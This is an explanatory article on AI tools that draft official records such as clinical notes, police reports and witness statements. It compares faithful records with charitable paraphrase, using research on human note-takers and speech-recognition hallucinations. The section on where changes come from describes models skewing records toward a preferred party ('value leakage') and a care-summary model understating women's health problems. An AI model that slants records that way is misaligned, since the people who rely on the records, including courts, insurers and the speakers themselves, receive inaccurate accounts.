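# Charitable Paraphrase and Faithful Record When AI Drafts Official Statements

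## What an official record is and how AI drafts one

An official record of a statement is a signed document that sets down what someone said so that people who were not there can act on it. Examples include a doctor's note of a consultation, a police report, a social worker's case record, and the statement an injured employee signs for a compensation claim. *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, points out that a police report can affect whether someone faces a charge, how an insurer assigns liability for a crash, and what an officer remembers in court years later. Most people who read these records never meet the speaker and have only the document to rely on.

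Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write the first draft of many of these documents. Doximity, a professional network for doctors, found that 29% of the US physicians it surveyed in January 2026 were using voice-based documentation tools such as AI scribes, up from 20% the previous April. *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026), an article on research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, reports that in British social work, one AI transcription tool alone was in use in 85 local authorities in 2025.

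A person or an AI drafting someone else's statement can record it faithfully or paraphrase it charitably. A faithful record keeps the content, doubts and admissions of what the speaker said and adds nothing. A charitable paraphrase makes the speaker sound clearer, more consistent or more deserving than they did in their own words. Even leaving out an "I think" can change who has to pay for an accident.

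### From speech to signature

AI drafts official records in much the same way in a clinic, a patrol car and a family's living room. A device records the conversation, software turns the sound into text, and a language model writes a draft from the text. A professional then checks the draft, someone signs it, and it goes into a file for others to use. In medicine, a product that records a consultation and drafts the note is called an ambient scribe.

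The recording, or the transcript where no recording survives, is the source, the only thing anyone can later check the record against. An audio recording holds only sound, so it misses a limp that a physiotherapist writes down but nobody mentions. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) separates the claims in therapists' notes that the transcript supports from those the therapist knew by watching and handling the patient, by measurement, from the chart or by clinical judgement. Recordings can also lose sound. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that microphone position may affect results, and suggests that buyers ask whether a product cuts out extended silences. A long silence before an answer can matter as much as the answer. Recordings also pick up things that nobody present said. The Federation of American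 Scientists memo describes a case in Utah where a film playing in the background reportedly led to a draft police report in which the officer turned into a frog.

Next, speech recognition software converts the audio to a transcript and labels the speakers. The language model usually receives only this transcript, so its quality effectively sets the quality of the note, as *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) observes. Drug doses are a weak point, since the audio doesn't show what is printed on the packet. The charity CARE, summarising the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews, reports that one tool produced "fishfingers or flies or trees" when a child was talking about their parents fighting. Other errors are harder to catch, and human typists make them too. In *For the Record*, Haworth, Tompkinson and colleagues (2023) found a police interview transcript in England containing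 the words "he met someone knew". That could mean someone he knew or someone new, and nobody could tell which from the page. None of the transcripts they studied represented emotion, such as laughter or crying.

The wording changes most during drafting. Some tools build a summary by lifting passages from the transcript (an extractive summary), while others combine information into new sentences (an abstractive one). Many also put the result into a template, which may lead them to write something under every heading. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of their notes. Some notes of telephone consultations included a physical examination. Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* describes a Lancet viewpoint in which Angela Woods and two co-authors argue that a scribe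 works more like a second clinician than a stenographer, because it selects and reformulates. They worry that scribes will leave out patients' uncertainty and patients' own explanations of their illness.

The measured loss from AI drafting depends on which facts are counted. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) examined the facts missing from AI drafts for 3,000 US primary-care visits and used a language model to assign a cause to each. Only 14.9% of the missing facts were in the transcript and dropped by the drafter. A clinician could supply nearly half by answering a short question, including facts that were seen but not spoken and facts lost to recognition errors. However, the study identified missing facts by comparing the drafts with a reference note drawn from the patient's health record, so it would not count a doubt that the patient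 voiced if the reference note also left it out.

Then a person reviews the draft. Under NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, clinicians are accountable for the accuracy of what enters the record and should check the output every time. It is less clear how well this checking works in practice. Parker writes that social workers told Ada Lovelace Institute researchers they spent anything from a few minutes to hours on checking, and that some had caught false reports of suicidal ideation. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave experienced police officers reports with planted errors, and the officers missed many of them, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. A well-trained department might do better, since this was a university exercise and the officers had no training in editing AI text. Reviewers can also lose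 their own recollection at this stage, because an officer who reads a fluent draft before writing anything down can no longer record what they remembered without it.

The signature changes the legal weight of the text, and it matters who signs. A clinician signs a clinical note and an officer signs a police report, but the witness signs a witness statement. Under section 9 of the *Criminal Justice Act 1967*, an English criminal court can treat a signed statement as if the signer had given the evidence aloud. The statement must declare that it is true to the best of the signer's knowledge and belief, and the other side can object to its use. A signer who knowingly includes a material falsehood risks up to two years in prison under section 89 of the Act (*False written statements tendered in evidence*), even if someone else chose the words.

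NHS England advises that once a professional has signed off a summary, the organisation could delete the recording and transcript, unless it needs them to monitor the AI tool. There are good privacy reasons for this, but a patient who later disputes the note may have nothing to check it against. In policing, Matthew Guariglia and Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, allege in *Axon's Draft One Is Designed To Defy Transparency* (Techdirt, 2025) that Axon appears to have designed its report-writing product to avoid audits.

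People who use an official record usually treat it as the statement itself. Haworth and colleagues report that lawyers and courts in England and Wales rely heavily on the transcript of a police interview, even when a recording survives. In their experiments, people who read a transcript of a suspect's interview were more likely to think the suspect was lying than people who heard the same words.

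### The worker and the ladder

In an invented case, a worker who has fallen from a ladder tells an interviewer, "I think the ladder slipped. I might have been rushing. It doesn't hurt that much, most days." An AI tool drafts a statement for the worker to sign: "The ladder slipped. I am still in pain."

A verbatim transcript would have given the worker's account word for word. A clean verbatim transcript leaves out fillers, false starts and repetitions, so that "I, um, I think the ladder slipped" becomes "I think the ladder slipped". A hasty editor could easily mistake "I think" for filler, but it is a hedge, a word or phrase that marks doubt or degree. "Might", "that much" and "most days" are hedges too.

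A record can be faithful without being verbatim. For example, a drafter might write, "The worker thinks the ladder slipped and may have been rushing. On most days it does not hurt that much." This changes the grammar of the worker's statement but keeps everything a reader would need to weigh.

Research on human note-taking provides useful terms for the ways a record can go wrong. In *From Verbal Account to Written Evidence*, Milne, Nunan and colleagues (2022) compared recorded witness interviews in England and Wales with the statements that police officers wrote from them. An omission is something in the source that is missing from the record. For example, one witness said "I didn't actually see any damage", and the officer left it out. A distortion is something the record states differently from the source, as when a witness's "few of the lads" became a "gang of youths". An outright contradiction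 is the extreme case of distortion. An addition is something in the record that is not in the source, such as the sentence "There were no obstructions to my view", which the witness had never said. Milne and colleagues call this an intrusion, and people who study AI usually call it a hallucination.

The ladder draft contains one omission and two distortions. Each of them affects the parties differently.

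| Change in the draft | Worker | Employer | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I think" disappears (distortion) | Has a firmer claim, and a firmer sentence to defend if an inspector finds the ladder sound | Faces a flat assertion that its equipment failed | Sees a settled cause and less reason to investigate |
| "I might have been rushing" disappears (omission) | Makes no admission, but gives up an opening to explain why they were rushing | Loses a possible defence, and a warning about the pace of work | Cannot weigh the worker's share of the fault, where the rules allow for it |
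| "It doesn't hurt that much, most days" becomes "I am still in pain" (distortion) | May receive more money, or look dishonest beside a medical note that records mild pain | Expects a larger claim and perhaps a longer absence | Sets aside too much, or suspects fraud |

At first reading, all three changes favour the worker, so this draft is a charitable paraphrase. The advantage lasts only until somebody compares the statement the worker signed with the recording, a doctor's note or the worker's own answers under questioning.

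The last change is the hardest to catch. "I am still in pain" is arguably true, since pain that is not too bad on most days is still pain. A reviewer who checks only whether each sentence is accurate could approve it, and so could the worker. But the sentence leaves out how bad the pain is, and the insurer's payment depends on that.

The same kind of editing can just as easily hurt the speaker. Removing the hedges could also produce "I was rushing and the ladder slipped. The pain is minor," which turns a possibility the worker raised in good faith into a confession.

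People disagree about whether a drafter should ever tidy a speaker's account. Some think that doing this for a nervous person only gives them what an articulate or well-advised person already has. Others think the speaker's doubts are part of the evidence, and that weighing them is the reader's job.

### Where the changes come from

If "I might have been rushing" is missing from the draft, a passing forklift may have drowned it out, or the speech recognition software may have garbled it. Technical error of this kind is the easiest cause to confirm, because the sentence will also be missing or mangled in the transcript. It does not inherently favor either side in a dispute, but it affects some speakers more than others. NHS England cautions that these products may work less well with some accents and regional dialects, for people who speak English as a second language, and for people with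 speech impairments.

If the sentence did reach the transcript, the language model left it out, and the cause may be a learned habit of smooth prose. Models learn to write largely from finished documents, whose authors had mostly made up their minds. A draft written that way presents a cause and an effect and leaves little unresolved. Human writers have a similar tendency. Milne and colleagues suggest that some officers edit a witness's account towards their own idea of "a good statement". Such a habit would operate regardless of who benefits. It would remove "I might have been rushing", and it would just as readily remove "I might have told the foreman it was wobbly", which helps the worker.

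A model that keeps the remark about the foreman and drops the one about rushing shows a preference for one party. That preference can come from the model's own values, such as favoring whoever seems more vulnerable. When those values shape an answer against what the user wants, this is called value leakage. The preference can also reflect unintended patterns in the training data. Lepone (2025) reports on a study of care summaries in which Gemma, a Google model, described women's health problems as less severe than men's and sometimes left out specifics about women's needs. It is debatable whether to call this a preference or a habit, but the summaries were skewed in one direction, and a care worker reading only one of them would have had little chance of noticing.

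A single draft will rarely show whether the AI is acting from habit or preference. Telling them apart takes many drafts of near-identical statements in which only the beneficiary changes. The distinction matters in practice because a better microphone will not recover a sentence that was transcribed and later lost.

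## How human record-takers change what people say

People altered each other's statements when writing them down long before software did. An AI drafter's error rate therefore means little unless compared with a human's, which depends heavily on the task. A police officer who writes a statement from notes and memory loses much more of what was said than a typist who can replay the recording.

### Police statements compared with the interview

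Researchers can rarely check a witness statement in England and Wales against what the witness said, because officers don't usually record the interview. Milne and colleagues were able to do so using material from a national evaluation of interview training published in 2001. Officers in six of the 43 police forces taped their interviews with real witnesses and victims for the evaluation, and two of those forces also provided the written statements. This gave 15 usable pairs of recordings and statements, from ten thefts, three cases of criminal damage, one assault and one public order incident. In every case the witness had signed the officer's handwritten statement as accurate.

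A coder compared each transcript with its statement and put every detail into one of six categories. Four are kinds of error: omissions, distortions, contradictions and additions. The other two are details the officer carried over correctly and facts the officer already knew, such as the witness's address. A second coder did the same for four of the pairs and got almost identical counts.

All 15 statements contained errors. Milne and colleagues published the counts for each one, and together they cover 3,572 details.

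| Category | Share of all details | Lowest and highest share in one statement |
|---|---|---|
| Carried over correctly | 66% | 19% to 87% |
| Already known to the officer | 6% | 1% to 20% |
| Omission | 15% | 0.6% to 52% |
| Addition | 7% | 0% to 21% |
| Distortion | 6% | 2% to 19% |
| Contradiction | 0.3% | 0% to 1.5% |

(The article's text gives 4.76% as the lowest share of omissions, but its own counts include a statement with 0.58%.)

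Individual statements varied widely around the averages. One kept only 16 of 83 details and dropped 43. Another contained 105 details that the witness never mentioned, over 40% of all the additions in the sample. Without that statement, additions fall to about 5%.

Many of the errors concerned details an investigator would want to know. One officer left out that the car "was definitely a Metro", and another left out that the youths wore no caps or glasses. One witness said that "one of them" was carrying a television, but the officer wrote "they", which attributes the act to the whole group. A witness who "couldn't hear what was being said" signed a statement in which one sentence began "I recall the conversation".

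The coders sorted details by whether they concerned people, actions, objects, surroundings, conversation or time. They had no category for doubt, so an officer who changed "I think he had a beard" to "He had a beard" might well have received credit for a correct detail.

An earlier British study discusses doubt but doesn't count it. Maxwell McLean, an inspector in the West Yorkshire force, compared tapes of 16 witness interviews from 1992 with the officers' written versions. According to Bennetto (1994), in *Police witness interviews 'were flawed'*, the officers left out 14 relevant items on average and 38 in the worst case. Four times, across three interviews, the officer wrote the opposite of what the witness said. McLean also noticed that once a witness had given an answer, "however uncertainly and haltingly", it was treated as fact, and the witness dropped the doubt too, especially if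 the officer seemed pleased. Some hedges therefore disappear during the interview itself, so a statement written at the end would probably leave out the first hesitant answer, which a recording would keep.

Experiments with mock witnesses had similar results. Milne and colleagues cite one by Günter Köhnken and two co-authors (1994), in which statements that interviewers wrote straight after the interview contained about two-thirds of what the witness had reported. In *A Comparison of US Police Interviewers' Notes with their Subsequent Reports*, Gregory, Compo and colleagues (2011) compared 13 investigators' notes and final reports with their interviews. The notes were 98% accurate but left out 68% of the information in the interview, and the final reports still left out 40% of what was relevant to the crime.

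### The missing questions

Gregory and colleagues found that much of the missing material was the interviewer's side of the conversation. The omission matters because a leading question can produce an answer the witness would not have given unprompted. In McLean's tapes, 65% of the questions were leading or otherwise likely to distort the answer.

Lamb, Orbach and colleagues (2000), in *Accuracy of Investigators' Verbatim Notes of Their Forensic Interviews*, found the same gap in 20 interviews with alleged victims of child abuse in Israel. The investigators' notes, which were meant to be verbatim, left out 25% of the relevant details the children gave and 57% of what the interviewers said. The notes also linked only 44% of the children's details to the right kind of question. When the investigators got this wrong, they tended to record answers to narrow questions as replies to an open invitation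 to talk. In effect, they had paraphrased their own questions charitably, which made the children's evidence look more spontaneous than it was.

A witness statement leaves out the questions altogether. In an earlier *For the Record* article (2022), Emma Richardson, Kate Haworth and Felicity Deamer describe how the officer turns a dialogue into a monologue in the witness's voice, so later readers cannot see what the officer contributed.

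Reports of interrogations have similar omissions. CONCEPT Professional Training's *Examining the (In)accuracy of Police Reporting and Interrogation* summarises an experiment by Saul Kassin and colleagues (2017). Sixteen experienced officers each questioned two innocent people about a staged theft while the researchers secretly recorded the sessions. In their reports, the officers understated how often they had confronted the suspects, offered leniency or presented false evidence. The researchers then gave students either a report or a full transcript. Those who read a report thought the suspect had been under less pressure and were more likely to judge an innocent person guilty.

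Kassin and colleagues also told each officer that one of the two suspects had been acting suspiciously. This had no significant effect, so the study found no evidence that officers slanted their reports against a particular person. But the researchers could easily have missed a modest slant, because they tested only 16 officers on a brief, low-stakes task.

### Why careful people get it wrong

Milne and colleagues offer several explanations, which they did not test against each other. The simplest is mental load. An interviewing officer has to listen, judge what matters, think of the next question and take notes. In an experiment they cite, people who did all of these tasks at once made more errors recalling a witness's account than people who only listened. People also tend to remember the gist of a conversation but forget its wording, which is usually where the hedges are.

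An officer's expectations may determine which details reach the written statement. An officer with little attention to spare is likely to retain details that fit a familiar picture of the crime, and "gang of youths" is more familiar than "few of the lads". When a witness gives an inconsistent account, the officer can record the inconsistency, alter it or leave it out, and readers can see it only if it is recorded. Officers who interview several people about one incident may also attribute one witness's words to another.

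The wish to write a good statement can also change what an officer records. Lawyers often complain that video-recorded interviews ramble and don't follow the order of events, so an officer has reason to write something tidier. Officers in England and Wales also learn a checklist called ADVOKATE, based on a court ruling, which covers points such as how far away the witness stood and whether anything blocked the view. The checklist may be why one of the statements includes "There were no obstructions to my view".

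Experience does not seem to cure these problems. In *When law enforcement interview witnesses and write their statements*, Walsh, Areh and colleagues (2022) tested 30 serving British investigators, most of whom had at least ten years' experience. Each interviewed a colleague or university employee who had just watched a short film of a crime, then wrote the statement. Counting omissions as errors, the statements were 87% accurate on average, and the worst was 52%. Only one matched the interview completely. Accuracy was unrelated to years of experience, but investigators whom the researchers rated as better interviewers wrote more accurate statements.

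Walsh and colleagues also checked the witnesses' spoken accounts against the film and found them 88% accurate, so writing the accounts down introduced about as much error as remembering the crime did. The conditions were favourable, since the investigators had taken a refresher course the week before and the interviews averaged 23 minutes.

A language model working from a transcript does not have to listen and plan questions at the same time, so the mental load explanation should not apply to it. The other explanations might, since models learn from records that officers and doctors wrote.

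### Doctors' notes

Doctors also write largely from memory, often after the patient has left. For *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, researchers filmed 49 visits to 11 clinicians at US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics and compared the notes with transcripts. The clinicians left out most of the issues patients had raised themselves. Nearly half of the notes referred to information or observations that reviewers could not verify.

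Neither finding proves carelessness. A note is a summary, and some of what patients bring up doesn't belong in it. A clinician may have taken an unverified fact from the patient's chart, or seen something that the camera missed. The reviewers also gave the notes an average score above 4 out of 5 on every item they assessed from a standard quality scale, except thoroughness. A doctor can evidently write a clear, well-organised note that leaves out much of what the patient wanted to talk about, and a reader who sees only the note will think well of it.

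Studies like this probably make clinicians' records look more accurate than they usually are. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* observed and recorded 12 emergency physicians without telling them its purpose. When they learned it, three withdrew themselves and their data over privacy concerns. *Lost in transcription*, a study of surgical ward rounds in Adelaide, kept its camera in plain view, which avoided the deception but gave staff a reason to write more carefully than usual.

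### Typists who have the recording

Suspect interviews are a better test of what people can do with a full recording, because police in England and Wales have to record nearly all of them. *For the Record* compared 25 suspect interviews and four witness interviews from one force with the official transcripts. It found no widespread problem with the words in passages that typists had transcribed in full, but at least two mistakes affected an important point of evidence.

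The layout could mislead even when every word was right. One suspect did not remember the act in question and said that, if there was enough evidence, they would own up and say "yeah I've done it". The typist put those last words in a new text box with its own time stamp, which separated them from the condition and made them look like a confession.

Most of these transcripts are only partly verbatim. The typist writes out the passages that seem important and summarises the rest, and the force gives typists no training in either task. A summary needs a reporting verb, and "Smith said", "Smith claimed" and "Smith insisted" suggest different things about whether to believe Smith. Typists left out pauses or marked them inconsistently, and a row of dots could mean silence, an interrupted sentence, two people talking at once or a switch from summary to full transcription. They left out crying and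 laughter on the grounds that including them would be subjective, but leaving them out also affects how the speaker comes across.

More detail does not entirely solve this. In the first of the experiments in which readers trusted a suspect less than listeners did, the researchers had made the readers' transcript themselves and included as much detail as an ordinary person could follow.

### Court reporters and dialect

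Court reporters have a narrower job than any of these people, because they take down every word instead of summarising. They must be certified at 95% or 98% accuracy. *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019) tested whether Philadelphia's court reporters could meet that standard with African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar.

In an online account of the study, Jones and Kalbfeld explain that 27 court reporters, a third of the city's official pool, each listened to 83 sentences recorded by native speakers of the dialect. They heard every sentence twice, with better sound than they were used to in court. On average they got 82.9% of the words right, but only 59.5% of the sentences. In 31% of cases the errors changed who did something, what they did, or when or where they did it. One speaker said "he don't be in that neighborhood", meaning that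 he isn't usually there. A reporter wrote "We going to be in this neighborhood", which wrongly places the speaker in the neighborhood.

Black reporters did not do significantly better than white ones. Jones and Kalbfeld attribute much of the problem to training, since the certification test relies mainly on the speech of lawyers and judges. Real testimony might be easier because a reporter can use the context, whereas the study used isolated sentences chosen for their dialect features.

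The researchers also asked the court reporters to paraphrase each sentence in standard English, which is not part of their job. The reporters got most of the paraphrases wrong, including some for sentences they had transcribed perfectly. This is a practical argument for keeping a verbatim record behind any summary. A summary alone passes on its writer's misunderstanding, but with an accurate transcript someone else can still interpret the original words, even if the reporter didn't understand them.

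### Choosing the right human comparison

These studies don't give a single human error rate. Walsh and colleagues count an omission as an inaccuracy, while Gregory and colleagues report accuracy and completeness separately, so the same statement could score very differently under the two methods. An AI company that reports 95% accuracy might be using either method. A fair comparison would give a person and an AI tool the same conversation and score both drafts by the same rules.

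A fair comparison between AI and human record-takers would also need a suitable person to compare against. An AI tool that receives a full transcript should easily leave out less than an officer who writes from memory, so doing better than that officer is little evidence that the draft is faithful. A typist with the recording, or a clinician with time to replay it, would be a harder and more relevant comparison.

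The police figures are also old and come from small groups. McLean's tapes date from 1992. Milne and colleagues used tapes from around 2001, though they argue that the way officers produce statements has hardly changed since. The forces in their study volunteered, and most of the cases were thefts, so the figures may not hold for a rape or a murder, where the witness has more to tell and the officer has more reason to be careful. It still seems safe to say that human records routinely lose and change relevant details, because every group of researchers found this. None of them counted hedges separately, so we don't know how often a human drafter would have kept the injured worker's "I think".

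## Turning recorded speech into a transcript

When a word is unclear, speech recognition software often writes a plausible one, whereas a typist can leave a gap or write "inaudible". Sometimes the software writes a whole sentence that nobody spoke, and the language model that drafts the record then treats that sentence as part of the conversation.

### How software turns sound into words

Systems such as OpenAI's Whisper use a single neural network to convert speech to text. The software first cuts the recording into short stretches and measures the sound's energy at each frequency over time. The network's encoder turns these measurements into a numerical description of the speech, and its decoder writes the text one word or part of a word at a time.

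At each step the decoder estimates P(next piece | audio, text so far), the probability of every possible next piece of text given the audio and the words already transcribed, and usually picks the most likely one. The earlier words help when speech is hard to hear. If a worker says "I fell off the" and a van drowns out the next word, "ladder" is a good prediction. *WhisperD* (2025), a study of speech from people with dementia, found that Whisper often relied on the preceding words in this way.

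When the audio contains little or no speech, the model can still predict the next piece of text, relying almost entirely on what tends to come next in its training data. Each predicted word influences the words after it, so one wrong word can lead to a fluent but invented sentence. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) describes this word-by-word process as worsening Whisper's inventions.

The network can also produce an empty transcript, but it has to learn when to do so. Some of the text Whisper makes up looks like it came from video captions. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found a subtitle credit at the end of one transcribed conversation. In another, a woman was describing her mother's death, and Whisper added "My wife, whom I loved so much."

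Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, describe invented text as one result of a broader failure in which the audio no longer adequately guides the transcript. When they bypassed parts of the encoder in two speech recognisers, skipping the last block changed nearly every transcript, while skipping the middle blocks made little difference. The link between sound and text therefore seems to depend heavily on the last block, although they don't claim to have found the whole cause of invented text in everyday use.

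### What Whisper invented in 2023

The best-known measurements come from Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*. They divided nearly 40 hours of research interviews into 13,140 short segments and ran them through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Invented text tended to change between runs, so the researchers looked for segments where the two Whisper transcripts differed and were longer than the human transcript, then checked those segments by hand.

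They confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%, which is nearly five for every hour of audio. Some of it was harmless, as when a speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter" and Whisper added a recipe instruction about softened butter. But when another speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added that he had killed a number of people. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained violence, false personal details such as made-up names or illnesses, or phrases typical of a video presenter. The true rate was probably higher than 1.4%, because the method missed any invented text that was the same both times.

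Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from other speakers. Silence or very faint sound filled 41% of the average aphasia segment, compared with 15% for the other speakers. Once the researchers accounted for pauses and the number of words, aphasia was no longer a clear predictor of invented text. Anyone who pauses a lot, including a frightened witness, may therefore face a higher risk of having invented text in their transcript.

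By December 2023, OpenAI had improved Whisper so that it invented text for only 12 of the 187 segments. Koenecke and colleagues ran the same segments through systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, found no comparable inventions, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen those segments because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison could not show how often the other systems invent text on other recordings.

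### What newer tests show

Later tests found that other companies' systems invent text too. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested seven speech recognisers, four based on Whisper and three from Nvidia, on recordings of company earnings calls with speakers from 27 countries. The researchers chose clips on which the systems disagreed most, and human annotators marked every word that did not match anything in the audio. Depending on the system, between 21% and 44% of the clips contained invented text. Rates in everyday use would be far lower, because the chosen clips were difficult.

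The words the systems invented were often short and ordinary. All seven invented "yeah" and "okay", and six invented "yes". These additions rarely matter in an earnings call, but an invented "yes" after the question "Were you rushing?" is an admission.

Speech recognisers invent text more often when the audio contains no speech, and the rate varies with the clips. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which one version of Whisper, large-v3, wrote text for 40.3% of such inputs. Aparin, Popov and colleagues report a rate of 87% for the same version on another set of clips in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026). In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three newer recognisers (Qwen3-ASR, FunASR and Seed-ASR) wrote text for 25% to 29% of noise-only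 files.

More general audio models can make the same mistake. In *MECAT* (2025), one of them wrongly identified the words "Oh no, I'm sorry" in a clip with no discernible speech. Two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models correctly identified both test clips as having no speech, but two clips are too few to rank the models.

Engineers can reduce the problem considerably. Aparin and colleagues adjusted Whisper's internal activity and cut its rate on those clips from 87% to 27%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* proposes a system that wrote text for only 4.5% of the noise files. But a council or clinic may not know which recogniser its product uses or whether the supplier has applied a fix. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) also notes that developers have trained other recognisers on Whisper's transcripts, so its faults can spread to them.

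Detecting invented text afterwards is harder. The best detector that Barański and colleagues tested on Whisper large-v3 caught 58.5% of the affected clips, and nearly half of its alarms were false.

### Accents and speech impairments

The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used it to test whether newer systems had closed the gap in accuracy between accents. They ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard US or southern British accent with the accent that had the highest error rate.

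The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented English. It narrowed significantly over the period in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it had begun to widen again with the latest releases. Choosing the worst accent each time makes the gaps larger than most speakers would experience. But most recordings were of people reading aloud, which should be easier to transcribe than a distressed person answering questions.

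Metzger and colleagues trace the problem partly to how developers test their systems. Of the 61 evaluations developers reported, only 12 considered accent. A new release can therefore get much worse for some speakers without its developers noticing. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026), which used role-played customer calls in 14 accents, also found large gaps in systems with good average scores.

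Transcription software can leave out words that people with speech impairments said, or add words they didn't say. In *WhisperD*, Whisper produced no text when a person with dementia spoke quietly, and made up text when it failed to recognise what they said. Someone reading the transcript would think the person had little to say or said strange things.

A transcript with a low error rate can also change the speaker's meaning. Barański and colleagues found invented text in transcripts with error rates as low as 6.25%, or one word in sixteen. If the worker says "I did not tie the ladder" and the software drops "not", that one error reverses the worker's evidence.

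### Pauses, repetitions and "yeah"

Even with a perfect speech recogniser, someone would have to decide how much of the speech to include in the transcript. Clean verbatim transcription removes fillers, false starts and repetitions. This makes most speech easier to read, usually without losing meaning, but in testimony the removed material can carry meaning.

False starts are probably the riskiest thing to delete. Suppose the worker says, "He pushed, I mean, I slipped." A clean transcript would give only "I slipped", because the worker abandoned the first version. An investigator would want to ask whether the worker misspoke or began to accuse someone and then decided against it.

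A repetition can mark emphasis or a struggle to remember. "It was, it was the left foot" might be an ordinary stumble or the only sign that the worker was unsure which foot. A long pause before "no" could mean fear, careful thought or difficulty with the language. Readers can consider these possibilities if the transcript gives the length of the pause, whereas a label such as "hesitated nervously" suggests only one.

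"Yeah" is hard to interpret in a transcript because people use it both to agree and to show that they are listening. An interviewer might say, "So you were up the ladder, it was nearly five, you were in a bit of a hurry," while the worker says "yeah" after each phrase. The transcript omits the tone and timing that might show the worker was only following along, so the last "yeah" looks like an admission of hurrying.

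Standard accuracy tests can hide some of these losses. Before scoring a transcript, testers usually run it through a program that standardizes spelling and punctuation. The English program that OpenAI released with Whisper also deletes "um", "uh" and "mhm". Since "mhm" often means yes, a system can omit a witness's answer without lowering its score.

Speech recognisers sometimes invent text where nobody is speaking, so many products detect and cut those stretches before transcription. This prevents some additions, but it can remove a pause that mattered. Keeping the original time stamps would solve most of this problem, since a reader could still see, for example, that eight seconds passed before an answer.

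### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

A transcription tool's effect in court depends on what a professional puts into evidence. According to a lecture to family lawyers published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026), court documents "frequently contain AI-generated content", partly because social workers use transcription tools.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied these tools through 39 interviews between spring and autumn 2025. According to CASCAIDr (2026), which advises on adult social care law, the study covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. Most interviewees were social workers who used the tools, and many valued them. Some said the tools halved the time they spent on documents, and others felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to take notes.

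The most serious error concerned suicide. *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*, from the British Association of Social Workers (BASW), quotes a social worker whose tool "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" although the client had "at no point" talked about it. CARE's summary refers to such warnings in official records. However, in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Oliver Bruff, a researcher on the study, described one instance, in which the social worker removed the claim before filing the record.

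Bruff also described wrong names, and drafts in which the weather or a family's pets crowded out a child's distress at their parents' arguments. One social worker called the language her tool used about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it. Bruff attributes such wording to the text the models were trained on. This is evidence that the tools can change the tone of a record, but the study did not compare drafts with recordings to measure how often this happens or to check whether the tools made the children's own words harsher.

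Interviews can show what kinds of error occur and how people deal with them, but not how common the errors are, because social workers can only report the ones they noticed. None of the interviewees said that errors had remained in their own work, but some said they were seeing apparent errors in colleagues' records. Interviews also can't establish whether the recogniser introduced the suicidal thoughts or the language model did while summarising. That would require the audio and the transcript.

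Bruff says councils' own evaluations tend to measure time saved, so they don't fill the gap. In the same CELCIS webinar, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, said the council's tool had produced more detailed and accurate records, but gave figures only for hours saved.

Public bodies now use these tools so widely that even rare errors would add up. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) reports that probation staff used one tool to summarise over 1.2 million meetings in under ten months. If one summary in a thousand contained a serious fabrication, more than 1,200 meetings would be misrecorded.

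### "I didn't say that"

In September 2026 the legal charity JUSTICE warned that a family court may have no way to find such an error. *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (Hilborne, 2026) reports the argument of the charity's deputy legal director, Ellen Lefley. Some tools delete the audio within 30 days as standard. If a council then relies on a record of suicidal thoughts to show that a child is at risk, and the parent denies saying it, the court cannot check. A parent who did say it can also take advantage of the missing recording to falsely deny it, which lawyers call the liar's dividend.

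Lefley also argues that suppliers have accepted the risk of invented text "as a design choice", because they use language models to fill the gaps that silence and poor audio leave. This fairly describes how the technology works, but the models also recover many muffled words correctly. A supplier that switched them off would probably produce transcripts with more gaps and more errors of other kinds.

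Family courts managed for decades without recordings of social workers' visits, and someone could make that point in reply to JUSTICE. When a parent disputed a note, the judge heard both people and decided whom to believe. This works less well with AI drafting, because the social worker may not have chosen the words in the note. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) raises the problem of a social worker who has to give evidence about such a record months later, without the audio.

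There are still good reasons to delete recordings. A recording of a home visit includes details that the note leaves out, such as a child's voice or a remark about a neighbour's health. UK data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and a large archive costs money and would do great harm if it leaked. Some social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute that children were uneasy about being recorded, sometimes because of earlier police interviews. Removing names doesn't always make people anonymous. Robert Webster, a family solicitor, told Today's Family Lawyer that contextual detail in a court transcript can identify people, especially in a small community.

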